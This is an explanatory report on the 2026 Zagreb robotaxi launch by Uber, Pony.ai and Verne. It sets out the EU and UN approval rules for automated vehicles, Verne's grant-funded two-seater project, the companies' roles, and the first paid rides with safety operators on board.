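# The Zagreb robotaxi plan of Uber, Pony.ai and Verne and Europe's robotaxi race in 2026

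## What a robotaxi is and how a self-driving car gets permission in Europe

A robotaxi is a car for hire that an automated driving system drives. Passengers book it through an app. It works only on certain streets, known as its service area, at certain hours and in conditions the system can handle. Some robotaxis carry a safety operator, a trained person who watches the system and can take over. A robotaxi with no safety operator in the car is called driverless. Companies in the United States and China have sold driverless rides for several years. Europe was well behind when, on 26 March 2026, the American ride-hailing company Uber, the Chinese developer Pony.ai and the Croatian operator Verne announced what they called Europe's first commercial robotaxi service, in Zagreb.

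Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, the Chinese developer Momenta and Waymo, the American company that shares an owner with Google, were testing or planning rival services elsewhere in Europe. Tesla was waiting for the Dutch vehicle authority to decide whether to approve a driver-assistance system that people often confuse with a robotaxi. Which company is first depends largely on what counts as a robotaxi service, and that depends on whether a person or software drives the car and what the authorities have permitted.

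### Who is driving

Engineers rank automation on a scale of levels from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. At Level 3, the person is not driving while the system is on but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system drives by itself within set limits and needs no human to take over there. According to The Star's *UN* (2024), a news report on the United Nations vehicle talks, Level 2 drivers must keep their attention on the traffic, while a Level 4 driver need not be ready to step in quickly, at least in limited areas.

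Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a Level 2 system despite its name. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in 2026 but says that a car with this system "is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but may not read a newspaper. According to the RDW, sensors check whether drivers' eyes are on the road and whether their hands could take the wheel at once. Drivers who keep looking away get warnings and eventually temporarily lose access to the system.

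The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving automated driving systems, contains the legal definitions for Level 4. Such a system consists of hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task": steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events on it and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include choosing the destination. The regulation allows for an "on-board operator", who may switch the system on or off, request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the car stands still, but who "shall not drive". Staff in an operations centre may give remote assistance, but they may not drive the car remotely.

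These definitions don't fit well with how companies test. Under the regulation, a car with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only when stopped, but a safety operator is there to take the wheel while the car is moving. A robotaxi that still needs a safety operator is therefore better thought of as a test vehicle, and in practice it gets permission under national rules.

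A Level 2 car always needs a driver to supervise it, while a Level 4 car under test has a safety operator as a precaution that the company intends to drop. The two look much the same from the pavement, because in both someone sits behind the wheel and does little most of the time.

### Three stages that headlines merge

Dropping that precaution takes time, and a company can announce more than one "launch" along the way. It often starts with paid rides with a safety operator on board. The company learns about demand, prices, pick-up points and its booking software from these rides, but outsiders learn little about the driving because they seldom hear how often the operator had to step in. The company also still pays for a person in every car, a cost that a robotaxi is supposed to remove.

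Driverless test rides have no safety operator. Both the company and the authority that permitted the rides have accepted that the system can drive without one. But the company still controls the conditions. It may restrict the rides to one route, or to employees and invited guests, and it may offer them for free.

Waymo sells driverless rides to the public in San Francisco. Anyone in the service area can book one, and no employee is in the car. A company can begin to find out whether the business makes money only when it reaches this stage.

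Descriptions of robotaxi services can blur the stages of a launch. In September 2026, when Popa (2026) reported on Zagreb in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, passengers could book through the Uber app and nobody sat in the driver's seat, yet the companies' own press release had the phrase "test rides" in its title. To tell which stage an announcement describes, one has to know who may book, whether they pay, and whether an employee is anywhere in the car, since a company can leave the driver's seat empty and put its operator in the passenger seat.

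### Approval before sale

In the EU, a manufacturer must get type approval, which is official approval of a vehicle model or component, before its cars may go on the road. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the rules, and the regulator checks them after they are in use. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says this is one reason why American and European versions of the same driving software are not comparable. Any national authority can issue a European approval, so a carmaker normally needs only one for the whole EU. The RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for complete vehicles and parts.

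The procedure is set out in Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the framework law on vehicle approval, which the European Union (2024) has since consolidated with its amendments. The maker submits documentation and vehicles representative of the type. Testing bodies called technical services then run the tests for the authority. Where a rule gives a range of test values, the technical services may pick any value in it, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known test. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the maker requests it and the authority agrees. After approval, the maker issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, and the authority checks production at least every three years unless another interval applies. The authority also has the right to access the software and algorithms.

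A carmaker must report every change to the approved particulars, and the authority decides whether new paperwork is enough, tests need repeating, or the changed vehicle needs a new approval. This duty is a greater burden for robotaxi makers than for ordinary carmakers because developers of automated driving revise their software all the time. An approval becomes invalid if it turns out to rest on false declarations, falsified test results or withheld data.

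### What a maker must show under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426

The ordinary approval rules assume a driver. Until 2022, makers of more highly automated cars could get only national approval, in Germany, France or the United Kingdom, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU Type Approval rules for automated vehicles Level 3 and beyond*. That year the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV), where EU member states vote on vehicle approvals, backed common rules, including Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. It covers fully automated vehicles used to carry people or goods within a predefined area, to carry them along a fixed route between two points, or for automated valet parking. Robotaxis normally fall under the first use.

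The maker first declares the conditions in which the system works, which the regulation calls the operational design domain. These include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, road type, lane markings and geography. The system must do all the driving within these conditions. It must respond properly to cyclists, wheelchair users, road works, ambulances and police officers directing traffic. It must also obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates and avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics or give its passengers' protection priority over that of people outside the car.

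The system must also diagnose its own faults and recognise when it is about to leave its declared conditions. If it reaches the limit of those conditions, or a failure prevents it from driving, it must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest possible place. Except in a severe failure, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. The car may set off again only after an operator or its self-checks have confirmed that the cause is gone. Passengers must be able to request a stop and, where the safety concept includes a remote operator, to call that person by audio and video.

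The maker also has a general duty, which underlies these specific ones, to demonstrate that the car is free of "unreasonable safety risks" over its lifetime. The European Commission defined unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The rules set no numerical limit, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The authority then judges whether the criteria and the evidence are sound. This approach is flexible enough for a young technology, but it makes approval depend heavily on the expertise of the officials who read the file.

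That file must cover the choice of test scenarios, the results and their uncertainties, and the credibility of any simulation. The maker also needs a safety management system, protection against hacking, an operating manual and a recorder that logs events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to remote staff. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) handles these applications. Its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists a certificate of compliance for the safety management system among the preconditions, so the authority checks the company's organisation as well as its car.

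### The limit of 1,500

Approval under this route comes with a yearly cap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets it at 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type in the Union. The count restarts every year, and cars from earlier years stay on the road. Press reports often garble this. Popa, for instance, set the Zagreb partners' goal of more than 2,000 European robotaxis against a route "capped at 1,500 units a year", which reads like a limit for the whole industry.

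The cap exists because the small-series scheme exempts fully automated vehicles from some of the ordinary approval rules. When the scheme began, the UK Government told Parliament that it did not expect the regulation to cover mass-produced cars for everyday driving. In 2022, the Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024, but it missed that date.

In 2026 it began to lift the limit, but only for parking. The March regulation added safety requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space at no more than 30 km/h. A companion act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in June, allowed cars with that function to be approved in unlimited series. The UK Government said this let mass-produced vehicles include a technology that makers could previously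 fit only in limited numbers. The change did not directly benefit robotaxis, but the Commission wrote of lifting the limit "starting with" parking, so other uses may follow.

It is unclear how much the cap matters today. Answering a parliamentary question, the transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, called the limit "the biggest remaining barrier" for highly automated vehicles, but noted in the same sentence that it far exceeds current deployment, so removing it will matter only for large commercial fleets in the future (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026, *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*). The cap clearly does not matter yet to a company with a few dozen cars, though it might worry an investor deciding whether to pay for a factory.

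### Article 39, for technology the rules do not foresee

A maker whose new technology conflicts with existing rules may instead ask a national authority for an exemption under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). It must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules, describe the consequences for safety and the environment, and prove with test results that the car is at least as safe and clean as the rules require.

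The authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the file to the Commission and the other member states. Those states may each accept the provisional approval on their own territory by writing to the authority. For the approval to be valid across the EU, the Commission must authorise it in a decision that the member states vote on in committee. If the Commission agrees, it may limit the number of vehicles, and the approval lasts at least 36 months. It must also start adapting the rules so that the exemption becomes unnecessary. If the Commission refuses, the authority must announce that it will revoke the provisional approval six months after the decision. Cars built before the revocation may still enter service in the countries that had accepted the provisional approval.

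The best-known uses of Article 39 so far are for Level 2 driver assistance. Ford obtained an approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and the Dutch approval of Tesla's system awaited the same kind of EU vote. Article 39 is not limited to driver assistance, so a robotaxi maker could in principle apply, but it would risk a refusal after its cars were already carrying passengers.

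### Permission to drive on the road

Type approval covers the vehicle, but the 2022 regulation leaves traffic and local transport services to the member states, so each state decides whether the vehicle may drive around a city with nobody at the wheel. Tzitzikostas conceded that few of them have traffic rules that allow highly automated vehicles on their roads. Where such rules are missing, a company has to apply for a test permit, which usually means an exemption from national law. The permit is valid only in that country, so the company has to apply again in the next one. The Zagreb rides likewise relied on permission from Croatia.

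Germany legislated early, with an act in force since July 2021 that allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in regular traffic within defined areas. A 2022 ordinance added the detailed procedures. Under the national scheme, the KBA grants the vehicle an operating permit, and the responsible authority in the federal state approves the operating area. The operator must appoint a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The car's keeper must insure that person as well. Companies that are not ready to meet these requirements can ask the KBA for a separate testing permit.

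The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved car drives, and it protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the system's driving. Approved cars must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Most of this needs secondary legislation, and the government plans to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. The act separately provides permits for automated passenger services, for which taxi-like operators also need the consent of the local licensing authority. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring forward small pilots under these permits, with no safety operator on board, to spring 2026. Britain also has its own version of Article 39, in the UK text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), under which makers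 apply for a type approval for Great Britain, so an EU exemption does not apply there.

Switzerland is also outside the EU, and its ordinance on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025. It allows motorway systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, automated parking in designated places, and driverless vehicles on officially approved routes. Cantons approve the routes, the Federal Roads Office approves the vehicles, and an operator in a control centre must monitor them. These rules suit a shuttle or a small robotaxi zone better than a service meant to cover a whole country.

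EU governments know this patchwork is a problem. A note from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded the need for closer coordination of permits, approval and operation. According to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), ministers from 18 member states, including Croatia and Germany, signed a declaration on cross-border testbeds on 8 June 2026. They promised to work on common approval principles and coordinated permit procedures. The declaration is a statement of intent and gives no company permission to drive anywhere. The announcement included €20 million for digital infrastructure.

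### The United Nations rules

Many of the technical rules in European vehicle law come from WP.29, a United Nations forum in Geneva. It brings together officials from several dozen countries, including all EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and the United States, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The forum's specialist group for automated vehicles, GRVA, dates from 2018.

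UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems" (Level 2), where the car helps and the human drives. It does not govern whether a car may drive without a human. Carmakers don't have to fit these systems, but any they do fit must meet the regulation's requirements. The European Commission added the systems to the approval table for cars produced in unlimited series through the 2026 act that also dealt with parking.

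On 24 June 2026 the UN forum WP.29 adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their approach resembles that of the EU regulation. They require a safety case from the manufacturer, a safety management system, credible testing and continued monitoring on the road, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended about ninety older regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without ordinary controls. One proposal before it was to let authorities approve the steering of cars that have no manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

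Countries voted on identical requirements twice, once under each of two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement, including EU countries, Britain and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. Members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, share technical rules, but each still decides for itself. A Chinese robotaxi maker therefore cannot simply use a Chinese approval in Europe. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote, which was unanimous.

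The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Connected Automated Driving had expected this to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to draft Regulation 185. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. That is very unlikely after a unanimous vote, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. The EU would probably then have to add it to its own approval tables. For Regulation 171, the EU took that step for cars in unlimited series more than a year after the UN text appeared in the Official Journal.

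### Two thousand cars in five countries

Suppose a company wants to run 2,000 identical driverless robotaxis, 400 each in Croatia, Germany, Austria, Italy and Sweden, under the rules of December 2026. It needs an approval for the driving system under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 and a small-series approval for the whole vehicle. A single authority, such as the KBA, can grant both, and they are valid in all five countries. But the evidence has to cover five sets of traffic rules, because the system must obey the law wherever it drives.

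Identical cars are one vehicle type, even if their colours differ, so the company can register 1,500 in the first year and the remaining 500 in the next. If it used two models with the same driving system, each would have its own allowance, and it could register all 2,000 in the first year.

The company then needs separate permission to operate in each country. In Germany it must appoint technical supervisors and get its operating areas approved, by more than one authority if the 400 cars are spread over several federal states. It also needs permission from Croatia. In Austria, Italy and Sweden it must establish whether national law allows driverless cars in commercial service. If not, it must apply for a test exemption, and the authority may limit routes, numbers or fares. In every city, the company must also follow local rules on taxis and passenger transport.

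Under Article 39, one country could grant a provisional approval and the other four could accept it in writing, with no fixed cap on the number of vehicles until the Commission decided. The company would still need permission to operate in all five countries.

If Britain and Switzerland took the place of Italy and Sweden, only 1,200 cars would need EU registration, and the small-series limit would not matter. But the company would have to meet the separate vehicle requirements of the British and Swiss permit schemes and get approval from local authorities in both countries. Regulation 185 could eventually spare it some repeated technical work on the driving system, since the United Kingdom and Switzerland are also parties to the 1958 agreement, but it would not replace any permission from a German state, a British licensing authority or a Swiss canton.

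## Verne, Pony.ai and Uber before March 2026

Verne originally planned to supply almost everything itself, including a purpose-built car, a factory to make it, an app, and charging depots. By March 2026 it was preparing to launch with a Chinese car and a Chinese driving system, and to share bookings with Uber. Pony.ai already carried passengers in China but had no commercial service in Europe. Uber had stopped developing self-driving cars more than five years earlier.

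### Verne and its two-seater

Verne has worked on robotaxis since 2019, for most of that time under the name Project 3 Mobility. Mate Rimac, whose group makes electric hypercars priced above two million dollars, founded it with two colleagues. Mobileye (2024), the Israeli company that was to provide the driving system, identifies them as Marko Pejković, now Verne's chief executive, and Adriano Mudri, who designed the group's Nevera hypercar.

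The founders designed the car with two seats. In SAFU's *Rimac Introduces Robotaxi*, an account of the 2024 unveiling from the Croatian agency that handles the project's EU money, Rimac explains this by citing research that most rides involve one or two passengers. The battery was meant to last 14 hours of driving, so a car could work through the day and charge at night. The car has no steering wheel or pedals. In *Robotaxi Rimac Verne*, Schwarzer describes a single switch between the passengers that can stop or start it.

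Rimac presented the car as part of a system with an app and a depot called the Mothership, where staff would clean, charge and service the fleet. The Croatian business magazine Lider (2024) reported that he promised the comfort of a billionaire's chauffeured car for the price of a regular ride. The factory was planned for Lučko, just outside Zagreb. Pejković said in June 2023 that building would start within months, according to SeeNews, but the news agency Hina did not report that construction was progressing until February 2025 (Mlinarić, in *First Croatian factory for autonomous electric vehicles to begin operations in 2026*). The site covers 28,500 square metres, and Verne expected up to 400 jobs there.

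Leaving out the steering wheel saved space but made Verne's two-seater hard to introduce gradually. A safety operator would have taken one of the two seats and had no wheel to steer with. Verne would have needed either improvised controls or a system good enough to drive without an operator from the first day.

At the unveiling on 26 June 2024, the car did not move when Rimac called it onto the stage. *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?*, an eyewitness account in The Recursive, reports that a man in the first row then stood up with a joystick in his hand. The failure is weak evidence about the driving software, since a person was steering, but it was embarrassing for a company that had promised full autonomy and had a large public grant. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković, who attended, reminded the guests of the grant.

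By the end of 2025 Verne had built 60 "verification prototypes". Simmonds (2025) reported in *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?* that Verne used them for crash tests, wind-tunnel work and checks of comfort, vibration, durability and energy use. The Croatian Vehicle Centre confirmed that the prototypes existed and that Verne had tested them, but the centre did not test the automated driving. The prototypes were therefore good evidence that Verne could develop a vehicle, but almost no evidence that the vehicle could drive itself through Zagreb.

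### The first choice of driving system

Verne always planned to get at least some of its driving software from other companies. In February 2024 it announced that the two-seater would use Mobileye Drive, a Level 4 system with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Mobileye said the two companies had already worked together for several years.

The Zagreb announcement of March 2026 did not mention Mobileye or explain why Pony.ai had replaced it. Juurikas (2026), in *Europe*, had a "gut feeling" that Verne was dropping Mobileye for the two-seater as well, but noted there was no official information. A practical reason seems more likely than a quarrel, because Mobileye's system still had to be installed in an unfinished car, whereas Pony.ai could deliver a complete car with its system already installed and in commercial use in China. In October 2026 Verne's operations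 director, Filip Cindrić, said that the company would not develop its own driving system and would focus on what passengers do during the ride, according to Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026).

Some critics regard the use of outside software as a breach of faith with the EU. *Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?*, a newsletter analysis from The Road to Autonomy, calls a homegrown European driving system "a central condition" of the grant. The published decision gives this claim little support. *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation*, a Lexxion legal commentary that quotes the decision at length, lists "knowledge and patents bought or licensed from outside sources" among the costs the grant could cover, and none of the passages it quotes requires a European driving system. The decision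 did require a level of automation that nobody had achieved.

### The terms of the EU grant

Croatia first set aside €200 million for the project in its 2021 recovery plan, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Croatia's recovery and resilience plan* (2021). The plan drew on the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Critics objected that the government had held no public tender, and the government answered that the project was of strategic national interest.

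The European Commission had to approve the grant because aid to a single company can distort competition. It did so on 25 May 2023 and capped the aid at €179,499,215. Verne was awarded that amount, which press reports usually round to €179.5 million or €180 million. By late 2025 it had received €89.7 million, almost exactly half. IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026) describes that money as an advance.

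The grant could pay for 45–50% of the research and development costs, including staff, equipment, buildings and contract research. The Commission published those costs only as a range of €300–400 million, but the grant's cap and percentage imply about €360–400 million. The money was for developing the two-seater, not for buying a fleet. Croatia intended to support charging and other infrastructure separately, with regional aid.

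To justify the aid, Croatia had to show that the project would not happen without it. The business plan put the project's net present value, meaning all future income minus all future costs in today's money, at minus €200–300 million. Several private equity and venture capital funds had refused to invest, and the company could not get bank loans because it had no track record and no income-earning assets. The plan counted only income from Zagreb because the company said it could not predict with any certainty when it would reach other cities.

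Under the decision, Verne must also pay Croatia 60% of any earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation above the business plan's forecast. For example, if the plan had forecast €50 million and the company earned €70 million, it would owe €12 million. Total repayments cannot exceed the aid Verne received, adjusted for interest. This "claw-back" is often confused with the separate penalty for failure. According to 24sata's *Safu se oglasio o robotaksijima*, the company must return the money if the funding agency terminates the contract, though the agency may apply a smaller financial correction instead. The question of whether Verne would have to repay anything arose in the autumn of 2026.

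Verne also had to work with the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, pay the full cost of the collaboration and let others use the results. The European Commission's *Research, development and production of new mobility vehicles and supporting infrastructure* lists among Verne's obligations 50,000 ride vouchers for people with disabilities or others who have difficulty using public transport. Simmonds reported that the contract also called for 50 to 100 of the cars in Zagreb.

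The hardest condition to meet was the car's level of automation. The decision describes a Level 5 vehicle, the top of the SAE scale, which could drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage, but no such car exists. The Recursive accuses the company of quietly lowering the aim to Level 4 while it brought in outside technology in 2025, but the change was visible earlier. In June 2024 Mobileye described a system that would work "within its operational design domains", and a car with such limits is by definition not Level 5.

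The deadlines also moved. The prototypes were due in the first quarter of 2024, then by April 2025, and finally in time for Croatia's eighth payment request to the Commission, which the government was preparing in December 2025. The whole project was due to end on 31 March 2026. That month Verne asked for an extension to 31 August, the last day on which Croatia could complete the milestones in its recovery plan.

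Money was probably part of the reason for these delays. The business plan called for €450–550 million between 2023 and 2025, with private investors providing up to 60%. The main funding round, announced in February 2024, raised €100 million. Earlier backers included the Korean carmaker Kia and Rimac's own group, according to The Robot Report, and the company then hoped to open in Zagreb in 2026 and in Britain and Germany a year later. Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested* reported that private funding was still only a little over €104 million by late 2025. Together with the advance, that makes about €194 million, less than half of what the plan called for. A partner with money and a finished car would have been attractive even if the two-seater had been going well.

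### Pony.ai's seventh-generation system

Pony.ai was one such partner. The company was founded in 2016, is led by James Peng and has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its seventh-generation system, Gen-7, combines its own software and hardware and can be fitted to different vehicles. In Zagreb the vehicle is the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV that Pony.ai adapted with the state-owned Chinese carmaker BAIC. The ordinary version has a range of up to 273 miles (about 440 kilometres) on the European test cycle, according to Dnistran in *Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service Will Hit The Uber App Soon*. The robotaxi keeps its steering wheel and pedals but has no front passenger seat, which leaves more room for the people in the back.

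Like most Level 4 cars, Pony.ai's robotaxis combine several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and tell a red light from a green one, but they work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distances and shapes precisely, but fog and heavy rain scatter its light. Radar works better in bad weather and directly measures how fast an object is approaching, but it produces a coarse picture. A computer merges the readings many times a second. It has to be in the car because waiting for a reply over a mobile network would take too long in traffic.

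The computer also compares what the sensors detect with a detailed map. Before the service began, staff drove around Zagreb recording traffic signs, pedestrian crossings, cycle lanes and tram tracks, and Cindrić said they used these data to adapt the system to the city. The map helps the car identify its lane and locate crossings that may be hidden, for example by a parked van. The map has to stay current, so the work in each new city continues after the launch. The system takes account of weather, road conditions and closures when choosing a route.

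The software has to recognise what is around the car, predict what each road user will do, choose a path, and then steer and brake. If a tram has stopped ahead and its doors are opening, for example, the software must identify the tram, predict that passengers will step into the road, decide to wait behind it and brake early enough to stop smoothly. If a cyclist then swerves around the tram, the software has to repeat these steps within a fraction of a second. Most of the difficulty is in prediction, because the sensors can measure where a person is but not where that person intends to go.

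Pony.ai trains this software partly with a world model, a simulation of how traffic behaves. In April 2026 it introduced a new version, PonyWorld 2.0. IAA Mobility's *Pony.ai Unveils New "PonyWorld 2.0" AI Engine* (2026) describes an added "intention layer" that lets the system evaluate and improve its own decisions, but gives no figures on how much better the cars drive as a result.

A car with nobody at the wheel also needs backup systems that can carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre the EU's approval rules require if the main computer, brakes or steering fail. The Zagreb cars are connected to an operations centre for unforeseen situations, but a remote employee cannot make up for failed brakes. Verne also limits the cars to 80 km/h as a precaution, although they can reach 130 km/h.

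In *From China to Europe*, a post on Pony.ai's blog, Peng said that rain, fog and snow were "not unusual conditions" for the company. He also said the cars would have to adapt to Zagreb's old street layout and its trams. His confidence came from experience in Chinese cities. He said Gen-7 cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen already earned enough to cover their running costs. Much of that experience would probably carry over to Zagreb, but only driving there could show how often the cars would need help.

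At the Beijing motor show in spring 2026, Pony.ai set a 2027 target of less than 230,000 yuan, about $33,000, for a complete robotaxi, including the base vehicle, driving equipment and battery (S&P Global's *Auto China 2026*). At that price, the 2,000 cars that the Zagreb partners later hoped to run in Europe would cost about $66 million before shipping, import duty, depots and staff. The target is for future cars and is not the price of the Arcfox models that went to Croatia.

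Outside China, Pony.ai prefers other companies to bear most of these costs. Under an arrangement it called "capital-efficient" in the same blog post, a local partner owns and runs the cars and deals with the authorities, while Pony.ai supplies the technology and may receive a share of the continuing income. This lets Pony.ai enter several countries without paying for a fleet in each, but it relies on its partners to get permits and gives up part of the revenue if the service does well.

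### Uber and other companies' robotaxis

Uber tried to develop self-driving technology itself until 2020, when it sold its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to the American developer Aurora, as The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) recounts. Since then it has offered other companies' robotaxis in its app. By March 2026 it had made more than 20 deals, including with Volkswagen, the electric-car makers Rivian and Lucid, and Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon. It also had arrangements with Pony.ai's Chinese competitors Momenta and WeRide.

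This strategy suits Uber because its main asset is its customers. A new robotaxi service usually covers only part of a city, so its own app is of little use to someone who wants to go anywhere else. Uber can send a robotaxi when the whole trip lies inside the service area and a human driver otherwise. The robotaxi operator gets passengers from the first day, and Uber does not have to guess which developer will have the best technology.

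This flexibility has drawbacks. Uber's human drivers bring their own cars, but a robotaxi needs a fleet operator to buy, charge, clean and supervise it, so Uber has to find such a company in each market or help to finance one. Its partners can also become competitors. Verne, for example, kept its own passenger app.

Uber and Pony.ai made an agreement in 2025 and planned a first launch in the Middle East. Their Zagreb announcement, reproduced in AAP's *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), did not mention that plan. Neither company was committed to the other in Europe. Pony.ai had a partnership there with Bolt, Uber's Estonian rival, and Uber could turn to other developers.

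### What each company lacked in early 2026

Verne's most pressing problem was that it had no car of its own it could legally operate. Even in October 2026, Cindrić said suitable rules for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals did not yet exist. The Arcfox temporarily solved this problem. It has ordinary controls, so a safety operator could sit behind the wheel while Verne tested the system and sought permission to remove the operator.

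Pony.ai needed a European company to deal with the authorities and run the cars. Verne had spent years preparing for this and had signed agreements with 11 cities in Europe and the Middle East, but it had never put a robotaxi into commercial service. Juurikas nevertheless considered Verne's role in getting European approval important for Pony.ai, whose other European partnerships seemed to depend mostly on the carmaker Stellantis and would not have brought the Arcfox to market.

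Uber had customers but neither a driving system nor a fleet. It needed this deal less than Verne did, because it could have waited for another partner to reach Europe first. It could offer Verne money as well as passengers, and when the three companies announced the partnership, Uber said it intended to invest an undisclosed amount.

The announcement came on 26 March 2026, five days before the EU-funded project was due to end, and The Road to Autonomy suspects that this deadline forced the deal. The newsletter points out that the grant decision also mentions a new mobility service in Zagreb, which Pony.ai's cars and Uber's app could help provide. The timing gives this theory some support, and a visible service is unlikely to have hurt Verne's request for more time. But the grant was for developing the two-seater, and running a service with a Chinese SUV would not complete that work. Verne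 also had enough reason to look for partners regardless of the deadline, because it was short of money and there were no rules for its own vehicle.

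## The Zagreb announcement and the first paid rides, March and April 2026

Pony.ai's cars were already being tested in Zagreb when the three companies announced their partnership on 26 March 2026. On 8 April, Verne began selling rides to people it had approved. It had about ten cars, each with a safety operator, and charged €1.99 per ride regardless of distance.

### The announcement of 26 March

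Under the agreement, Pony.ai supplies the driving system. Verne owns the fleet, runs the service and seeks the approvals. Uber and Verne each offer the rides in their own app, and Verne coordinates the use of the cars across the two, according to the companies' joint announcement.

This leaves Verne with most of the local work and much of the risk. It has to look after the cars and employ the safety operators, and the Croatian authorities will turn to it if a car blocks a tram line. Uber mainly has to add a new kind of ride to its app. The companies did not disclose how they would split the fares or who would pay for crash damage.

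Uber also "intends to invest" in Verne. Later reports tended to treat the investment as already made. For example, The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) described Uber on 8 April as already "investing", but gave neither an amount nor a date.

The partners' largest promise was a fleet of "thousands of robotaxis over the next few years". They hedged most of their statements about the future, writing that they "plan to collaborate" and would "potentially" expand to other European cities and markets. They said more firmly that road tests had begun and that they were preparing to charge fares.

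The companies gave no launch date beyond "soon" and no fleet size for Zagreb. Most importantly, they did not say whether a safety operator would ride along, and Dnistran noted the next day that this was unclear. Readers of the announcement could not tell whether Zagreb would get a trial of a few cars with an operator in each, which would lose money on every ride, or thousands of driverless cars, which could be a business.

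On 26 March, the claim to be first was also still a prediction, because other companies were preparing services elsewhere. *A Croatian startup, Uber, and Pony.ai are bringing a commercial robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026) listed trials by Waymo and Uber in London and Uber's plan to deploy automated cars in Madrid during 2026.

### The service that opened on 8 April

At first, customers could book only through Verne's app. The cars ran every day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. in an area of about 90 square kilometres that included the wider city centre and the airport, according to Pony.ai's announcement, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). Pony.ai wrote that the Uber app would follow "soon". Uber bookings began more than four months later, on 19 August, when the cars still had operators, according to Matanović (2026) in *Zagrepčani od večeras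 kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*.

Pony.ai did not mention the operators in its press release, but Verne did in its launch statement. According to Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), Verne said that trained operators would be on board during the early phase and that the cars would become driverless once the authorities agreed and the service was safe and reliable enough. Some press coverage missed this, including bne IntelliNews' *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), which reported on launch day that the public could now book "driverless rides".

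The public also could not book rides freely. Verne's App Store description, which AppGoblin's *Verne* (2026) copied, begins with the warning that "using the app requires approval" and sends applicants to a waiting list. Pejković said in Claims Journal's *Europe’s First Robotaxi Service Is Underway in Croatia at $2.33 a Ride* (2026) that about 300 people had access a month after the launch and another 4,000 were waiting.

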